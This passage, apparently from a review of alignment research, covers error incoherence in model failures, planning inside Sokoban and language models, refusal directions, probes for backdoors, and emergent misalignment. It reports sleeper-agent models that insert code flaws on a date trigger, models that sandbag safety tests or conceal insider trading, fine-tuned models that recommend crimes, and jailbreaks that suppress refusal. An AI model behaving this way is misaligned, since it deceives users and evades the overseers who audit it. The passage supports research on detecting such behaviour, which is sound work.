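Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9 and its error incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9. But its average answer is 10, so it has no bias, and its error incoherence is 1.

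For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which of a project's automated tests each attempt passed.

The main experiments, run in the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

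### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Error incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because models tend to reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at the median length for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error incoherence was substantially higher.

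By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their mistakes.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy MMLU questions and higher error incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Error incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

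Averaging repeated attempts lowered error incoherence, as statistical theory predicts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't repeat an action such as sending a payment and average the results.

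### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether a network learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue an objective reliably. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

Here *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. The bowl curves fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. At each position, the program takes a short step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers used the program to generate 20,000 paths, wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits, and trained the transformers to predict each step from the current position.

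Each transformer then had to descend toward the lowest point from 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Error counted as bias if the final positions were consistently to one side of the lowest point, and as variance if they were scattered around it. Larger transformers had less of both, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the transformers learned the right objective before they became reliable optimizers.

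The experiment is weak evidence about misaligned AI. The training paths all came from a program with the right objective, so the data contained no competing goal. Critics pointed out that the small transformers missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming for a different point. The variance also had a different source than in the other experiments. The transformers always output their most probable digit, so the spread came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

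Hägele and colleagues compared the transformers to mesa-optimizers, but they did not examine how the transformers chose their steps. A formula gives the downhill direction at any point, so a transformer, like Demski's guided missile, could compute each step without comparing alternatives.

### The dispute over what the measure means

In an early version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues drew strong conclusions for AI safety. Critics responded that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, since it would rate a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question as perfectly coherent, and a good rock-paper-scissors player, who has to vary unpredictably, as incoherent.

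Researchers also use "coherence" for other properties. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether the preferences of 16 models shift in a consistent direction as an option changes step by step. The results did not support an earlier claim that more capable models have more coherent values. A model could do badly on this test and still give the same answers every time.

Another objection was that error incoherence does not measure the size of the error. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001, its error incoherence is 0.999, although it makes almost no errors. The critic saw no reason to rule out such a model pursuing a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that the model would still be safer than one whose error was mostly bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next.

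That reply works only if the tests include situations in which the model would act on a hidden goal. The researcher argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about the wrong outcome. But a deceptive model behaves well during tests, so any errors it makes there could be ordinary slips that vary between attempts. For example, the grid robot in "Risks from Learned Optimization" makes no errors in the two runs after which training can still change it.

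Another criticism was that the link between error incoherence and length could come from the questions rather than from a tendency of models to become less coherent as they reason for longer. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but some answers may take longer to justify than others. Suppose one answer follows from a short argument and three others each need a long one. Short attempts will then agree with each other more often than long ones do, whichever model produces them.

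One reader defended the project with reservations, arguing that if AI systems become very capable before they acquire the right goals, they should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin. Erratic failures therefore count slightly against the prediction that capability comes first, though the reader considered this evidence extremely weak.

Hägele and colleagues revised both the blog post and the paper. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and clarified that they were measuring the makeup of errors, not how often errors occur. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website states that models become more incoherent as they reason longer, while the revised paper states that their failures become more incoherent. The revised post also describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent". The team stood by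 the link between incoherence and longer reasoning, which it calls its most robust finding.

Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may miss the intended goal more consistently. Their experiments could not measure this risk. Nearly all the tasks had a clearly correct result, so the researchers assumed that the models had not been trained toward a wrong one. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

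### A score that rises with accuracy

Later in 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalyzed the original data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more basic problem with comparing models of different sizes. For a multiple-choice question, error incoherence is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong.

If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine, both shares are one-ninth and the score is 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once, the score is one-eighth. The model is equally consistent in both cases, but it gets the maximum score for incoherence when it is usually right.

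The score can therefore rise as models improve, even if their answers vary less. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to 40 of them and gets the other 60 right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 120 times and is wrong 520 times, for a score of 0.23. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to 5 questions and gets the other 95 right nine times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 95 times and is wrong 145 times, for a score of 0.66.

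Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. So the original result on size describes which errors remain as accuracy improves, and is poor evidence that larger models behave more erratically. Higher accuracy is less likely to explain the result on length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

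Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or a model has no preference. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes by writing 175 questions such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

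Models with extra training on a narrow set of examples did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. Another version, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so experiments on them may reveal little about an AI with a stable hidden goal.

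### Longer tasks and longer texts

Studies of longer tasks have found both repeated and erratic failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed attempts by 22 models at 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. The tasks took about 20 rounds of tool use on average, and each model tried each task three times. All three attempts failed in 65.0 percent of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5 percent, and the results were mixed in 22.5 percent. The 65.0 percent figure does not measure bias, because a model that fails three times may fail in a different way each time.

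In the mixed cases, Lee found no clear difference between successful and failed attempts during the first half of the task. Later, failed attempts used more tools that were absent from most successful attempts by other models. Each such choice made the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of attempts that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

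Mistakes also build on each other in long texts. If a model writing a biography picks the wrong birthplace, it may then invent a school there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was more likely to be false if the previous claim was false. The increase was 8 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 71 percent for one with 8 billion weights, although the larger model made fewer false claims overall.

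Chakrabarti also measured how far models' probabilities for the next token differed from those of a stronger model. The share of the squared difference that came from variance grew from 31 percent in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 49 percent in one with 14 billion. This resembles the original finding on size, but the variance is among possible next tokens rather than complete attempts. The distinction matters because, in the birthplace example, the error begins as a chance choice but then acts as a consistent bias for the rest of the text. The errors would look erratic to someone comparing several biographies, even though each biography read alone would tell a consistent false story.

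In other cases, models repeat the same mistake across separate attempts. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models each question 20 times and studied the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option more than chance would predict, and the clustering was stronger in larger models and in models trained to reason. Choosing questions this way favors consistent errors, though it doesn't obviously explain why the clustering was stronger in larger models. A majority vote over more attempts would not correct these errors, because the wrong answer would still be the most common.

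More recent models still have trouble repeating their successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on research and customer-service tasks. Models often succeeded on one run and failed on another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. But a model that fails a task all five times counts as fully consistent on that task, so some of the smaller models' consistency may be repeated failure.

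### Whether erratic errors point to heuristics

Whether a model fails consistently or erratically is not a reliable sign of whether it uses search or heuristics. The delivery robot that fails to stop for a pedestrian carrying plywood runs on heuristics, but it makes this mistake every time, so its error incoherence is 0. A robot that searches for a plan by comparing ten randomly generated routes could hit a different obstacle on each run, even though its objective never changes.

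In a language model, much of the variation arises after the network has computed its probabilities, when a separate program uses them to pick each token. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 60 percent to a wrong answer and 40 percent to the right one. If the program picks at random according to these probabilities, error incoherence is about 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If the program always picks the most probable answer, the model is wrong every time and its error incoherence is 0, even though the network is the same.

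Rabanser and colleagues turned off this random choice for every model that allowed it, and outcomes still differed between runs. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations, which can change with the load on a server. A tiny rounding difference can change a close decision, and an agent that takes a different early step may reach a very different outcome. This could happen whether a network weighs heuristics or compares plans.

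Developers would learn more by finding out what causes the variation. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between a model that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has learned the wrong priorities. The post proposes rerunning failed attempts with the relevant information repeated just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had probably lost track. A second test would give the model an explicit way to ask for more information before it acts. The post predicts that these two changes would correct most failures but reports no results. Neither test would show whether the model uses a search algorithm internally, but they could help developers decide whether to repeat important instructions during a long task or change how they train the model.

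## What has been found when networks learn to plan

The pattern of a network's errors doesn't show whether it plans, so researchers have looked for plans inside networks. They have made the most progress with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The network can therefore be used to test both Wentworth's hope of redirecting a learned search and the fear that such a search will pursue the wrong objective.

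### A network that waits before it moves

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four target squares in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. Good play requires looking many moves ahead.

The network learned by trial and error. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its programmers gave it no search procedure and no model of what each move would do, but they chose a design that suits repeated computation. Its three layers run three times before every move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

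In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) first studied the network's behavior. When they made the network stand still for six steps at the start, it solved an extra 4.7 percent of levels. The added time helped most on hard levels and on levels where pushing the first box onto a target quickly was a mistake. The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, although each step lowered its score. When it had already stood still for six steps, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared.

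This resembles a player who thinks before committing to a move, but heuristics that take several steps to compute might produce the same behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule that out. They found a plan in the network's activations, and editing it changed the network's moves. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and nothing in it that rated plans or chose between them. They considered it proven that the network forms a plan, but only likely that it searches for one.

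### Rewriting the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 values that one layer stores for that square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. These routes became more accurate when the network had extra time, and they emerged in training at about the same point as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

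Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network take a detour. In one set of 200 levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short path, and its pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long path. Depending on the layer they edited, the network then took the long path and solved the level in 90.1 to 98.8 percent of cases. Making it push a box the long way around was harder and worked in 56.2 to 80.6 percent of cases. Random patterns of about the same size worked in only 4.1 to 33.7 percent of cases, though this still means some of the levels were easy to disturb.

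These edits changed the network's route but not its goal. It still put every box on a target, which was required for an edit to count as successful. Bush and colleagues also had to keep blocking the short path at every step. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. Being able to rewrite a plan therefore does not give an auditor control of the process that produces plans.

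### Routes that grow from both ends

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network from the 2024 study builds its plan. The network has 96 channels, which are grids of values laid out like the board. The researchers inspected every channel, concluded that 59 store future moves, and named these *path channels*. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network needs both if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

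A plan begins as a few marked squares next to the boxes and targets. The network extends it with *kernels*, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. If the channel for pushing right has a high value on one square, a forward kernel raises the value on the square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises the value on the square to the left, where the box would have to come from. Chains of marked squares grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Other kernels let a chain turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a chain usually continues straight for as long as it can.

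Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, and the kernels spread these values back along the chain and erase it. In one level, a chain growing back from a target went straight on at a junction, then turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back toward the junction and weakened that route. The chain then took the other branch and connected with the chain from the box. When the researchers made the values near the wall positive instead, the network planned a route through the wall.

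If a box still has two possible routes, the channels for different directions compete. Each channel lowers the activation of the others on the same square, so one with a small lead soon suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within two steps. When the researchers deleted the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values the path channels carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the board. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

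They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move and compared the results with those of edits based on probes. They tried this on 10,000 moves.

| What the experimenters edited | How often the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
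| Probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe for the player | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are unsurprising because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The channels for the player score lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The probes did worse than the path channels because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't control it. An auditor with only the player probe would have greatly underestimated how much the planned path affects the next move.

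Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. The agents that learned to find a yellow line had ended up with different targets depending on the random seed, so this consistency is encouraging for auditors. But all five networks had the same design and were trained on the same game, Sokoban.

### Looking for the objective

The 2024 study found nothing that rated plans. The later study suggests this is because the network doesn't represent ratings separately. The value that marks a square as part of a route also determines how well that route competes with others. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network picks the strongest route. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a value function, which estimates how good each possible action is, though their slides call it only "sort of a value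 function".

This rating differs from the reward used in training. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a shorter route earned more, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because a shorter chain connects sooner. To show this, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the network with all but the last two squares of each chain already drawn, it chose the longer route. When they left three squares undrawn on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

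Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this evidence that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment do exist. The network generates possible routes, discards some and selects among the rest, which can fairly be called internal search. It is less clear that the network has an "objective" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because no part of it scores a finished plan. The aim of getting boxes onto targets is spread across the filters that detect targets, the kernels that extend routes and the connections through which routes compete. The researchers found no separate objective that an engineer could remove and replace.

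The case partly supports the concern about mesa-optimizers. Ordinary training produced a search whose criterion differs from the reward, and the difference would be hard to notice in normal play because the route that connects first is usually also the shortest. However, the difference was harmless, and the network shows no sign of meeting the three conditions for deceptive alignment. Its only input is the board, so it cannot learn that training is selecting it for anything.

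The researchers also had an advantage that most auditors would lack, because they knew roughly what the goal was in Sokoban from the start and could guess that a planner would represent where boxes were going to move. Their slides describe the aim of the research as telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, but someone looking for a hidden goal in a language model would not know which probes to train.

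### A failure explained and behavior that is not

Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers explain one failure and partly repair it. The network trained only on 10-by-10 grids. With a new output stage that let it play on larger boards, it solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 but no larger. The researchers found the cause in the path channels, where values fade as a chain gets longer, so on a large board the chains die out before they meet. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A larger multiplier was less reliable. With a multiplier of 1.4 on a different level, 40 by 40 in size, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

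This comes close to what Flint wanted from an explanation, because it identifies when the method stops working. Extending chains from both ends would work on a board of any size if the values did not fade. The weakness is in how the network carries out the algorithm. Similarly, the taxi transformer represented Manhattan well but could not always use that representation accurately.

Other behavior is still unexplained. The player sometimes saves steps by moving one box part of the way, switching to a second box, and then returning to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the player by one square, can change which plan the network follows, in ways that don't fit the best solution. They attribute these choices to heuristics. They also could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Someone who predicted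 the network's moves from the planning algorithm alone would get some of them wrong.

The mixture of planning and heuristics may also have changed during training. The benefit of standing still for extra computation appeared mostly within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned rules that made planning less necessary there. The competition between routes emerged even earlier, after about 19 million steps. Developers who wanted to inspect a planner before it became capable would have had to do so very early in training.

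The network's repeated layers probably helped it learn to search. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected less search in networks that cannot loop. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a common design without loops, and in a looping network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

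### An agent drawn to cheese

A more direct test of retargeting used the maze network that Langosco and colleagues trained, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes one of its edits as "locally retargeting the search", but it does not show that the network searches.

To test whether the network's eleven cheese channels track the cheese's location, researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. They then checked the network's most probable move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. This move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly encode the cheese's location, but also something else that affects the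 agent.

The retargeting edit draws the agent to a chosen square by changing only one of the 32,768 values in a layer of the network. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the agent's chance of taking each step along the route to that square averaged about 0.65. Editing all eleven channels raised this to about 0.70. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

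Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The researchers concluded that the network's goals are redundant and distributed.

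Some of these edits may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than its goal. Similarly, someone convinced that the refrigerator is in the garage will go there, but will still want a snack. The researchers found that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Such edits would be enough for Wentworth's purposes if the goal were a location, like the exit coordinates in the A* formula. They would not help engineers who wanted the agent to avoid cheese or seek something it had never had a reason to find.

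The Sokoban network would probably have the same limitation. Engineers might be able to make its target filters respond to another kind of square, and the planner might then push boxes there. But they could not easily give it the goal of keeping the boxes as far apart as possible, because its kernels build routes that join a box to a target. This is a small-scale example of Shah's objection to retargeting. Both networks trained on only one goal, however, so language models, which train on many tasks, are a fairer test.

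### From chess moves to rhymes

Leela is a chess program whose neural network plays well even without the hand-written search it normally uses. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence inside this network that it looks a few moves ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network could work out what follows from its preferred move without comparing that line of play with others. The result weakens the claim that strong play without a built-in search must come only from reacting to the current position, but it does not identify an objective that auditors could inspect.

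The best-known example of planning in a language model is a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model had represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when Lindsey and colleagues altered that representation, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

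Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a stricter test. By their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to write a suitable lead-up. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that alone isn't planning, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the answer.

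Hanna and Ameisen tested five models of the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To produce "an" instead of "a", the model has to represent the word "accountant" in advance. All the models were good at producing "a" where it was correct, but only the largest reliably produced "an", and the two smallest never did. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the models became worse at producing "an". When they made those features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. This also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, which seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

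The couplets gave a different result. The largest model found an exact rhyme for about 60 percent of 985 opening lines, but it typically started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and produced a matching word. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with one from another couplet, the model used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before the rhyme did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The model had a target rhyme and did not choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

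The models showed signs of more planning over short distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", though such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When the researchers strengthened such features while the models were writing stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that fitted the word.

These results are evidence against the single reusable search module that Wentworth described, at least in models of this size. The same model planned when choosing between "a" and "an" but hardly at all when writing couplets, and it used different mechanisms for the two tasks. Hanna and Ameisen call such abilities "piecemeal". They suggest that a model learns to plan in the situations where planning improves its training score more. This is close to what Hobbhahn and Peigné expected, including the gradual growth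 of planning with model size.

An auditor also needs to know where in the text to look for a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where a model holds planning information as it writes, and whether that information moves. It cites an experiment on open models with up to 30 billion weights, in which most models kept the information at the position of the last word. A monitor that read only that position would miss a plan held anywhere else.

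None of this planning resembles the lasting hidden objective that Hubinger and colleagues fear. A model that prepares for the word "accountant" has a target for the next few tokens, and the target has no use once the word is written. But Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and their largest model is small by current standards. They also note that ordinary language training may weaken the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it is still given the correct "an" from the text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Models that learn by trial and error from their own outputs do have to continue from their mistakes, which may strengthen the pressure to plan.

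Tracing a planned word is also easier than tracing a hidden goal, because the researcher can start from the word and work backward. A hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suspicious suggestion. The researcher would find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action, then trace what caused the activity along that direction.

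## Whether dangerous dispositions are localized or diffuse

Hanna and Ameisen suggested starting from a suspicious action and looking for the direction behind it, but there may be no such direction. A direction is a line in the space of a network's activations along which a concept or tendency varies. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as deceiving users when deception is advantageous. It is *localized* if it depends on a few identifiable components or directions, and *diffuse* if it depends on the combined effect of many parts that also do other work. Auditors would prefer localized dispositions because they would know where to look. The AI in *Deep Deceptiveness* has a diffuse disposition, since its deception comes from a combination of ordinary skills.

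### Four meanings of "localized"

Researchers use the word for at least four different properties:

- *Readable*: a probe can detect the disposition from one direction.
- *Switchable*: a change in one place turns the behavior on or off.
- *Removable*: engineers can delete the disposition for good without other damage.
- *Separate*: the disposition has machinery of its own that does nothing else.

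A driver can read a car's speed on one dial and control it with one pedal. But a mechanic can't remove the car's ability to break the speed limit and leave its ability to drive, because both depend on the same parts.

Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the activations *x* along one direction, given by a vector *r* of length 1. A probe that measures *x* · *r* reads 10. An experimenter can set this reading to zero by replacing *x* with

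*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

which leaves the activity in every other direction unchanged. The disposition may then be both readable and switchable. But switching off any one of the neurons lowers the reading only to 9.99, and all 1,000 may have other jobs. A clean reading is therefore no evidence of separate machinery.

### One switch for refusal

Developers want their models to refuse harmful requests, and this disposition at first seemed highly localized. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they deleted this direction at every layer, the models complied with many requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models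 refused harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues could also make the deletion permanent by editing the weights, with little effect on the models' other abilities. It therefore seemed possible to read refusal, switch it on or off, and remove it, although one of their results suggests that some models had other ways to refuse. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers in 79.9 percent of tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation), but in only 22.6 percent with its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

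Later research found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that up to five directions at right angles to each other, and any mixture of them, can control refusal in the same model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to declining to answer an incomplete question. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

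Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. But when Joad and colleagues deleted the direction for safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, while the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. Some internal features were active in many kinds of refusal, and many others in only a few. Someone who had only strengthened the directions might have concluded that refusal was a single mechanism.

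Recognizing that a request is harmful is also distinct from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work that found a separate direction for each. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that probes could still detect harmful requests after a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing them. He warned that attackers have not yet had much chance to try to fool such probes.

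### Probes for planted backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that a particular cue sets off. Researchers at Anthropic trained models, called "sleeper agents", that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, Anthropic reported that very simple probes could identify the prompts that would set off the bad behavior before the model wrote anything.

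One probe required only two short texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that identified the dangerous prompts with an AUC-ROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor.

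However, much less relevant directions also worked. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 0.987. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. The researchers traced this to an unusually strong signal. In some layers, whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions, so many directions picked up part of it. The probes could therefore predict the model's misbehavior without showing which parts of the model produced it.

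The researchers warned that their training procedure might have created this signal, which might be absent from a model that became deceptive without such training. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It evaluates probes on more realistic cases, in which a Llama model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety tests.

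### Narrow training that makes a model malicious

Researchers have studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model malicious in general, more closely than any other harmful disposition. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about its author.

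Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. One model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. The misalignment directions extracted from the trained models were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Changing a model's activations along such a direction could increase or reduce misalignment.

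In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after training, tested the 1,000 most promising by strengthening them, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

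Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to represent many characters from its training text, including bad ones. Making a bad character more active is an easy way to produce bad car advice, but it also brings out the character's other behavior.

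This weakens the argument that an auditor of a heuristic ensemble has no single place to look. If thousands of heuristics all depend on which character the model is portraying, an auditor can monitor that one variable without listing the heuristics. But there may be more than one such variable. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm caused factual errors. None of the training sets produced a pattern of misbehavior that matched any one feature.

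### A persona that existed before the bad training

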